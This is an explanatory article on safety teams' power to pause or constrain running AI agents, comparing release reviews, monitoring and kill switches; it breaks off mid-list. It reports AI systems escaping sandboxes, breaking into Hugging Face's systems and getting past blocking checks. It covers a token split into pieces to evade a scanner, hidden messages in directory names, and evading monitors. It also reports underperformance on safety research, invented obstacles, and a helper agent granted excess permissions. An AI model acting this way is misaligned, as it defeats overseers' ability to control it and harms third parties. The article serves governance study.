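# Continuing safety authority over running AI agents

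## Release reviews, running agents and the power to stop them

Continuing safety authority is the power of a safety team to pause or limit an AI system while it is running. AI companies have built most of their safety policies around release reviews (also called pre-deployment gates), which are one-time checks that a model must pass before the company makes it available. A company can have both. Interest in continuing authority grew in the summer of 2026, after an unreleased model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the break-in happened during testing, before any customer had used the model.

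### Agents and the settings in which they run

An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's code repository, to pursue a task over many steps, often without a person approving each one. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, but an agent with a programming task writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and may repeat this for hours.

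That persistence can carry an agent past the limits its developers set. In a post on the safety of long-running models, OpenAI described a model that spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, then got round the restrictions and went ahead with an upload to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Earlier, less persistent models had given up on that part of the task. Many controls for AI assistants check each action separately, blocking forbidden steps and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI concluded that when a model acts on its own for hours, days or weeks, these checks no longer reveal the intent behind the whole sequence of steps, called the trajectory.

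A running system is any agent or model that is acting now, whether or not it has customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement from November 2026, has separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. This division would fit most large developers.

Research here means training and testing. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, the model may already be running code and calling tools. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, says one difference from customer use is that a model in development may not yet have completed its safety training. Developers therefore rely heavily on containment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the November statement, reports that OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after the Hugging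 Face break-in so that frontier models train without a live internet connection.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, often before any public release. Models are less isolated in this setting because an agent needs access to a company's work to help with it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, among other things. The company therefore relies more on the model's training, system-level protections and real-time monitoring.

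In external deployment, customers run the model through a product or a programming interface. The developer then has to deal with users who want to misuse the model as well as faults in the model, both at large scale. A release review usually takes place just before external deployment, by which time the agent may already have run in the other two settings.

### How a release review works

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is a well-developed example. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

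Each kind has two thresholds. A model counts as "High" if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and as "Critical" if it could open a new route without ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

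The review begins with automated tests, for which OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. Testers use the model's strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even so, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal advisory group reads the results and may ask for deeper work, such as red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the system misbehave. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a further report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

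OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, but for a Critical model it must have them during development, whether or not it ever plans a release. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard. If a model reached that level, its rule was to halt further development until it had specified them.

So the framework applies beyond the point of release. It covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must guard against misalignment, in which the model causes harm of its own accord, before large-scale internal use. A major change in how customers may use an existing model can reopen the review. The appendices also mention uneditable logs of agent actions and security staff on call around the clock.

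Still, each decision covers a model or a deployment, and the trigger is usually a finding about what the model can do. If evidence emerges that the safeguards are not working as expected, OpenAI commits to validating it and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI also has an urgent route to its leadership for fast-moving risks. The text leaves open whether on-call staff may stop an agent themselves in the meantime.

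Other developers have written similar policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features it lists include a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the protections are ready, and timetables for evaluating models before deployment, during training and after deployment.

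On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised that it "will evolve" its framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Constantin described this as a rewrite, which is stronger than OpenAI's own wording.

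OpenAI seems not to have finished revising its Preparedness Framework, and no new version is known to have appeared by mid-November 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI says it is still "working on a framework to codify these practices", which may or may not mean a revised Preparedness Framework. These practices centre on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May is a separate document that explains how the company's practices match Californian and European law, and it leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. On the public record, the thresholds of April 2025 still apply.

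### Stop authority and what it is not

Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or team to pause or constrain a running system without needing the consent of the people who run it. A pause is a reversible halt that can apply to one session or a whole training programme. A constraint leaves the system running but limits what it may do, for example by taking away tools, network access, permissions or users.

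The most important part of this definition is consent. A safety researcher who has to persuade the head of a training run may have a good deal of influence, but the decision stays with a person who has a schedule to keep. Recognition also matters, because unless the people who run the system know of the power and accept it beforehand, they may spend the minutes in which a pause would help arguing about who is entitled to order one.

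Monitoring agents does not give anyone the authority to stop them, though a company that watches its agents closely can appear to have them under control. In the system that OpenAI described in August, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity. The company estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored activity. The system produces alerts, but somebody still needs the authority to act on them. Using that authority also depends on knowing when there is a problem. OpenAI had no such monitoring running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's report of an account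 by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Even a person with full authority to stop that model would have received no alert from this source.

Oversight here has the narrower sense of reviewing what a system and its operators do and holding someone to account. Regulators and companies often use the word interchangeably with control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates the two, based on a review of writing on management and on AI. The paper defines control as operational work, done before or while a system runs, in which engineers and managers act on the system to prevent a failure. It defines oversight as work that takes place after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and that relies on detection, repair and incentives for the future. It also takes from older management literature a description of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain,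 circumscribe, or terminate action", and the last three verbs come close to describing stop authority. Under this distinction, a safety engineer exercises control by pausing an agent, and a board that reviews the pause a month later is exercising oversight.

Manheim and Homewood draw the boundary between oversight and control a little differently from everyday speech, because they also count an anomaly alarm as passive, preventive oversight. They add that preventive oversight ultimately requires control, since an alarm prevents nothing unless the person who hears it can intervene. They also concede that the classification depends partly on where one draws the edge of the system. In their example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector, the inspector oversees the system if she is outside it and is part of its control if she is inside it. For stop authority, the label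 matters less than whether she can reject the product. Manheim and Homewood warn of processes that include a human to tick a box, with no room for independent judgement, and a person in that position has very little authority even with a button to press.

Unlike monitoring, a technical off switch provides a means of stopping the system, but it doesn't determine who may use it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, an announcement of November 2026, describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that each research job gets an identification number from Control Room and sends it with every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue. When a stop instruction arrives, Control Room marks the job as terminated and the software rejects further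 requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporary storage that helps the system handle the volume of checks. If Control Room fails, all requests for model output also fail.

OpenAI put the switch at this point because research jobs are scattered and their code changes often, which makes them a poor place for a critical protection. *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, an article in the Indian technology publication CIOL, notes that the surrounding program may keep running after a stop but can get no more output from the model. The switch is useful because a safety team would otherwise have to rely on each project to shut itself down correctly. However, the 35 seconds begin only when the instruction arrives. The article points out that someone or something must first decide to intervene, and that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the switch.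 The system covers only research infrastructure. Raj reports that OpenAI has separate ways to take down deployments that serve customers.

### When a safety function is embedded

A safety function is embedded if it works while the system runs, can change what the system does, and keeps its mandate after release. These tests apply to a job and its powers, whatever the department is called.

For example, a red team that a company hires for the last few weeks before a launch tests a running system but has no power to change what the system does. The team reports the faults it finds, and other people decide whether to repair them, postpone the launch or carry on. Its mandate ends with the contract. Manheim and Homewood likewise class red-teaming before deployment as oversight, because someone else must fix the problems through control or watch for them afterwards.

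A log reviewer reads the records of what agents have done. This work can continue after release for as long as the company runs the model, and the agent may well be active while the reviewer reads, but the actions in the log have already happened. If the reviewer discovers that an agent copied confidential files yesterday and can only report it, the function is not embedded. It would be much closer to embedded if the company let the reviewer revoke the agent's access immediately. The reviewer would still learn of the copying late, but in time to affect the agent's next step.

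An on-call safety engineer's authority depends on what she may do when an alert comes. If she can only wake the head of the training run, she has no power to stop it herself. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This gives a safety engineer a part in stopping a system while it runs, although it is unclear from the announcement whether she could do so over a researcher's objection.

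It is harder to tell whether her mandate continues after release. OpenAI required the monitoring behind these alerts for all use of Astra with tools, but Astra was still unreleased at the time. It also required the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, in models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. If the engineer's duty ended when customers gained access, her function would not be embedded, however quickly she could stop a training run.

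## Why a review before release is not enough

The argument for continuing authority has five premises. Tests differ from real use. A long series of actions can go wrong even if each step looks acceptable. Agents can do harm in training and internal deployment, before any release review. Their tools, permissions and users change after the review. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The evidence is much better for some of these premises than for others, and accepting all five is compatible with keeping the review.

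### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes in detail a model whose failures the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI had built the model to work on its own for very long periods. About two months before the post, it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI saw the failures when it allowed limited internal use of the model under monitoring.

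The GitHub upload happened when OpenAI set the model a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit through GitHub, and the model followed those. In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions that had succeeded on its problem, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's systems. An automated check blocked its first attempt, but the model then got past the check. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get round the restriction.

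After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access, then restored it in limited form once it had added new tests and safeguards. The post gives neither the number of incidents nor the length of the pause, so it is weak evidence of how often such models misbehave. It is better evidence that the failures were real, since OpenAI had little reason to invent them.

### Tests and real use

OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a similar view from Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI policy think tank GovAI, who thinks the evaluations laboratories publish before a release may not have been representative of where the models have actually run.

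Small differences between a test and real use can greatly change how an AI agent behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. According to the accompanying safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A real user might write either version of the instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives a higher figure from AISI's later report, 29.2% of runs, which may cover different runs or count them differently.

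Some failures come to light only because people are using the model. The AI commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's alignment researchers on a problem they first noticed while Astra was doing safety work. Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. The researchers then built a test with matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on the others. One of the researchers said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. For the release review, though, the motive matters less than the fact that the researchers built the test only after they had noticed the problem in use.

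The best objection to this premise is that engineers never test under exactly the conditions of use, yet their tests still predict a good deal. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that models with better scores on a test of whether they respect warnings also tended to do better in production. Developers can also make tests more realistic. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had both Astra and the older Sol continue each one from the same point, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A judge model asked to pick the real trajectory from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73.

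These results are good evidence that tests before release have some value. However, the tests compare models on kinds of failure that someone already knows how to label. OpenAI found that improving a model on tests derived from real incidents made it safer in production, but the company had to see the incidents first. AISI says that finding failures with no precedent in earlier models "remains an urgent and open technical question".

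### Acceptable steps, unacceptable trajectories

The model that sought other systems' private solutions is the clearest example of the gap in step-by-step checks. Asking the user to approve sensitive steps can also fail, because the model may proceed without approval. In AISI's simulation, Astra tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases, but the only reply was an automated message, and in 27% it went ahead regardless. Help Net Security reports that the message told Astra to use its best judgement, and that Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written it.

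The length of a run also changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so a model might obey a rule throughout a short test and break it some hours into a real task. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, describes two further difficulties. Failures often come from interactions among an agent's planning, memory, tools and users, so testing each part separately can miss them. An agent can also take different paths from the same starting point. OpenAI met this second problem when it replayed its own incidents to check the new safeguards, because the model did not necessarily repeat the misbehaviour.

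Developers can test whole trajectories before release, and OpenAI says it is extending its evaluations to longer interactions. But a task that occupies an agent for a week takes roughly a week to test once, and because the agent's path varies, one run shows little. Developers can therefore test only a small part of what a long-running agent might do. Monitoring a running system is easier because it only requires judging the trajectory that is actually happening, though the monitor must detect problems in time.

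### Harm before release

This premise has the best evidence of the five, because outsiders suffered the harm. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that during its own evaluations, its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Help Net Security attributes this access to a misconfiguration that left a third-party testing environment connected to the open internet.

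In both cases the testing itself was dangerous. Gioino reports that OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off, while Anthropic ran Claude without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Release reviews depend on such tests. A company that relies on the review alone therefore has to run a capable model before deciding whether it is safe, and with fewer protections than any customer would get.

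OpenAI has responded by holding the review earlier. It now requires Astra-based models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them as coding agents, followed by a period of restricted use. In September it went further and said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Earlier review is a strong objection to the claim that no review before release is enough. The July incidents show that a review just before release comes too late, but an earlier one might have been enough.

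An earlier review has less to examine, however. Before a training run, the model does not yet exist, so reviewers can judge the containment and the plan but can only guess how the model will behave. OpenAI says it tracks flags for misbehaviour from step to step during reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Someone needs the power to make those decisions while the run is in progress. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that covers AI risk, raises the more basic worry that safety checkpoints usually apply once a model is already close to dangerous, when thieves could steal it or it might try to escape. Some experts conclude from this that developers should slow down earlier. Authority over running systems would not fully address that worry either.

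### Changes after the review

OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026. On 29 September, within four weeks of the model's release, it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on the same model. Until then, people had mainly used Astra in chat and coding tools.

An agent can quickly change its own circumstances after release. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks and repair them. Astra gave the helper every action available across its connected chat, code and task systems, switched off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run, although the user had asked for far less. Only 0.063% of Astra's simulated tasks were flagged at this level of severity, but this one would have left behind a second agent with permissions that no reviewer had considered.

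Researchers know little about how quickly safety evidence goes out of date. Mirto and colleagues classified 105 of the 262 papers they reviewed as mainly about behaviour and only 14 as mainly about whether a system remains valid over time. The gap is wide, although a single reviewer screened the papers and the counts measure the amount of research rather than its quality.

Developers can reply that major changes already reopen the review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including after deployment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that the company must update its assessment if capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, and that it reviews the framework at least every 12 months. The appendix on dots suggests that OpenAI revisits its safety reporting when it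 launches a new product.

Reviewing an agent again after a change works if the developer made the change or hears about it. It works poorly when a customer connects the agent to a payroll system, or when the agent widens its own access in the middle of a task, because nobody will convene a review within the hour. Only a control that is active at that moment can limit the agent. However, none of the incidents described so far began with a change after a release review, so the claim that a review before release is not enough rests more on reasoning than on a record of harm.

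### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators usually measure it by reading the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and counting the runs in which the model mentions that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, did this for Astra before release, and OpenAI did it in its simulation of internal coding work. The system card includes both sets of figures.

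| Model | Setting | Runs showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, "xhigh" reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, "xhigh" reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated internal coding | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulated internal coding | 2.8% |
| Several models | The original, real coding work | 0.76% |

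Apollo's rates are not comparable with OpenAI's, because Apollo built its scenarios to tempt the model into misconduct, while OpenAI's tests continued ordinary work. Within each setting, the newer model recognised the test more often. The trend seems to have continued with the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that it showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. All these figures count recognition only when the model writes it down, so they miss silent recognition.

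Apollo had three days for its work. It concluded that, given the awareness and the short time, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* records that Apollo had reached much the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from another developer, Anthropic. In both cases, Apollo said that its tests could not settle whether the model was dangerous.

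A model's recognition that it is being tested does not invalidate the result. OpenAI's December post describes a study in which models that reasoned a lot about how someone would grade them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they knew they were being watched. And when OpenAI set aside every simulated coding task in which Astra or Sol had shown awareness of being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

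Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation does make the result harder to interpret, since a model's guess about its situation can push its behaviour in either direction. AISI could not tell how far the suspicion had influenced Astra's attacks. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the targets were fake, the tests would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted out of bounds, so a model could also do real damage by mistaking a real network for a test.

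The release review is less reliable when models can recognise tests, but a developer cannot simply rely on monitoring instead, because monitoring has a similar problem. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information than Sol's, and that telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI expects that if later models continue in this direction, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Its monitors already failed to flag the underperformance on safety research as misalignment, and people had to notice the problem themselves.

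### Whether later control could replace the review

If a company accepted the five premises but dropped its release review and relied on monitoring and a quick stop, it would give up the point at which stopping is easiest. Before release, no customer depends on the model and the company controls every copy, while a pause after release interrupts other people's work. The review also has some force in practice. Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit control, cites his court testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

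Stopping an AI is more disruptive the later it happens, but that is a reason to stop early more than a reason to prefer any one procedure. When OpenAI paused its long-running model, only its own staff lost access. A pause in training can set a company back further, because its rivals keep working. 80,000 Hours argues that this setback will grow as AI takes over more of the research, because a competitor could then make several months' progress during a one-month pause. A company that expects pauses to become this disruptive has reason to decide in advance who may order one.

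A company can also use a promise to monitor a model after release as an excuse to release it too soon. OpenAI presented the July episode as support for "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing models in stages and learning from each. In July, the release went only to a limited group inside the company. The same argument would sound just as persuasive for a launch to millions of people, where any failures would do far more harm.

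Astra's release is a fair test of this worry. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Apollo's verdict was narrower and concerned only what its own tests could show. OpenAI also relied on other evidence, and said that in a release on this scale the main protection was the model's alignment, with monitoring as an additional layer. Yet it listed broad monitoring among the most important facts about the launch's safety, in the same document that reported that monitoring had become less effective. Nobody outside the company can say whether the promise of monitoring brought the release forward. A review can reduce the temptation to release sooner on that promise if it credits a developer only for monitoring that has worked on the model in question, and only where someone has the authority to act on the alerts,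 which makes continuing authority a condition of release.

Irreversible harm is the hardest objection to answer for anyone who would do without a review. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes "instantaneous or irremediable" harm one of the criteria for the risks it tracks, and stopping a system afterwards does little against either kind. Even the harmless GitHub upload shows the problem. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it, one of them from an Anthropic model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, warns that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does damage.

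Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model, is the extreme case. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot shut the model down, monitor its use or recall it, so the release review is the developer's last real control.

A developer may have time to act if a model stays on the developer's own computers. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitoring system. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built the system partly in response to this incident, so the test favours it. Still, the replay shows that a serious failure can leave someone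 with authority a long time to stop it.

The best reply to all three objections is that reviews and continuing control serve different purposes. A review determines whether a model should have more access, while stop authority covers what the model does with the access it already has. OpenAI combined the two in its policy of 18 November 2026. It evaluates both the model and the safeguards at each stage, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and again before external deployment. Between those reviews, OpenAI monitors frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. However, OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and outsiders must rely on the company's own account of how strict the reviews are. Still, by adding more reviews as well as more monitoring, OpenAI has in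 effect conceded that one check before release was too little.

Continuing authority over running agents is therefore needed as well as a release review, not in place of one. Mirto and colleagues take a similar view of classical software testing, which they consider still necessary for agents but no longer sufficient. Continuing authority without a release review fails for any model that could do irreversible harm, and fails completely for open weights. How much to rely on each depends on the setting. During training there is no finished model to review, so safety must depend mostly on containment and the power to stop. Before a wide release, the review can draw on everything that training and internal use have revealed.

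## Kinds of pause and constraint

A safety team that can intervene in a running system has to decide how much of it to stop. The table lists the main choices, from refusing a single action to withdrawing a released model from customers. The downsides listed are typical, but they can be much worse if the intervention interrupts important work.

| Intervention | Unit stopped | What goes on running | Cost | How easily reversed |
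|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | One tool call | The agent, which may try another way | A short delay, or a harmless step lost | At once, by allowing the action |
| Pause a session | One agent's work on one task | Other sessions, and any programs or helper agents already started | Delay for one user | Easily, if the agent's progress is on record |
| Withdraw a permission or credential | One kind of access | The agent's other work | Failed tasks for everyone who shares the credential | Easily, by issuing a new one |
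| Cut network access | Traffic in and out of one environment | Computation inside it | Tasks that need outside software or data fail | Quickly, once someone has checked the route |
| Halt a class of workloads | Every job of one type | Jobs of other types | Many teams lose work at once | Slowly, if each job needs its own check |
| Suspend internal deployment | Employees' use of one model | Older models, and perhaps the model's training | Staff lose a tool they rely on | In stages |
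| Halt a training run | Further training of one model | Other runs, and saved copies of the model | Idle hardware and lost time | Easily from a saved copy, though the model keeps what it has learned |
| Roll back or withdraw a released model | The version customers use | An earlier version, and any downloaded copies | Customers' products change or break | Easily on the developer's own servers, but customers may have moved on |

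Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a narrow constraint called auto mode, in which a classifier model checks each tool call and allows or blocks it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue, or asks the user.

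An agent that is refused an action can still look for a way around the refusal. When a scanner stopped OpenAI's long-running model from using an authentication token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that if Claude keeps attempting blocked actions, the system eventually pauses and asks the user for permission.

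A company can also replace a pause with a constraint. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and barred them from the internet when it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI used most of these kinds of pause and constraint in its response to the Hugging Face break-in. According to its technical report on the incident, in the first hours of 20 July staff shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Later that day they blocked ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation where the trouble had begun, and cut outbound network access for one of the company's research services. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped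 all training connected with the model.

### The smallest stoppable unit

How much evidence a team will want before pausing depends partly on the smallest unit it can stop. Suppose a team should pause when the probability that an alert is real, multiplied by the harm a pause would prevent, exceeds the cost of pausing. In an invented example, the harm would be $10 million. If the team can only shut down the whole company's research, at a cost of $5 million, it should wait until it is more than 50% sure the alert is real. If it can pause the one suspicious session for $1,000, a probability of just over 0.01% is enough. An organisation that can only shut down everything will therefore hesitate to act, and its concern about the cost will usually be justified.

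OpenAI reports that immediately after the break-in, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then examined each workload separately before deciding whether it could resume. The security work as a whole brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The coarse stop also interrupted safety research, which OpenAI then moved to its newly secured environments ahead of other work. A safety team that can only stop runs this broadly may therefore have to interrupt its own work on the problem.

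OpenAI is now building tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or evaluation task, which would let people responding to an alert stop much smaller groups of evaluations. OpenAI accepted a very expensive stop in July, which counts slightly against the argument about hesitation. But by then it had strong evidence that its agents had attacked another company, and the argument concerns cases where the evidence is weaker.

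The calculation also assumes that the small stop prevents the same harm as the large one, which it did not do earlier that month. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents overloaded Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and caused an outage by 4 July. The security team blocked one route to administrator powers, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. By 8 July the agents had found another way to the internet and rebuilt their message board, this time by hiding messages in directory names. Three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

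The team had repaired a service and left the agents running because the response leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating. A narrow stop disturbs very little, which makes it attractive but can also make it inadequate. When a team doesn't know the cause, it is safer to begin with a wide stop and release the parts that turn out to be unconnected. Wide stops can also miss things. OpenAI found one more saved version of the model still in light use on 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown of the whole family.

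### OpenAI's session-level pause

The safeguards that OpenAI described on 20 July 2026 for its long-running model include a pause that software can trigger. A monitor checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds one, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user can then inspect the session, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions, and let the work continue if the alarm was false.

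To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to other machines under its user's name for no good reason, then tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. In another, it ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. Both cases were mild partly because the model's attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, though it did not publish how often the monitor paused a session or how often users overruled it.

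The safety team has stop authority here in the sense that it can pause the agent, but it may not be able to keep the agent paused. The monitor doesn't need the user's consent to stop the session, and a safety team can reasonably exercise its power through software that it controls. But the person who lifts the pause is the one who wants the task finished. If that person can restart the agent a minute later on their own judgement, the safety team has only delayed the agent and drawn some attention to it, and that person still decides whether it continues.

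There are still good reasons to ask the user. A monitor may flag the model for using a login the user meant it to use, and often only the user can confirm this. A safety team could not examine every pause if thousands of employees ran agents all day. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative, so some false alarms were to be expected, and it has since tuned them to interrupt less.

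Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve command after command stop paying close attention. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Anthropic's classifier caught more dangerous actions in internal evaluations than developers did when they clicked through the prompts by hand. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result, and the result concerns frequent requests about single commands. Users may well take more care when pauses are rare and they have a whole trajectory to examine, but a user's approval is still weak evidence that an action was safe.

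A more serious objection is that the user may be accepting a risk on behalf of other people. Users can waive their own rule against editing a folder, but they have no standing to approve a model's attempt to enter a colleague's machine or upload files to a public website. The July mechanism is best described as a compulsory check by the user, and it falls short of stop authority as long as the user alone can lift every pause. It would come much closer if users could lift only the pauses that concerned their own instructions, and someone outside the project had to lift those over shared safety boundaries. OpenAI's August rule, which brings in its safety and security teams for the most severe alerts, was a step in this direction.

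### Graduated response

A graduated response is a set of interventions that become stricter as evidence of trouble grows. It lets a team respond modestly to a weak warning and decide in advance how to respond to a stronger one. OpenAI is working towards tiered responses of this kind, with fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. For reinforcement learning, it plans separate thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during the run, and correcting it before the next run.

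The most detailed proposal comes from military AI. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, sets out a framework that continuously measures how much control a commander has over a group of agents. It uses six measures, each scaled from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control):

- how closely the agents' interpretation of instructions matches what the operators meant;
- how far a correction changes an agent's behaviour, as a share of the change intended;
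- how closely an agent's confidence in its main assessments matches the operator's;
- how much of the agent's "irreversibility budget" remains;
- how recently the operator and the agent confirmed a shared picture of the situation;
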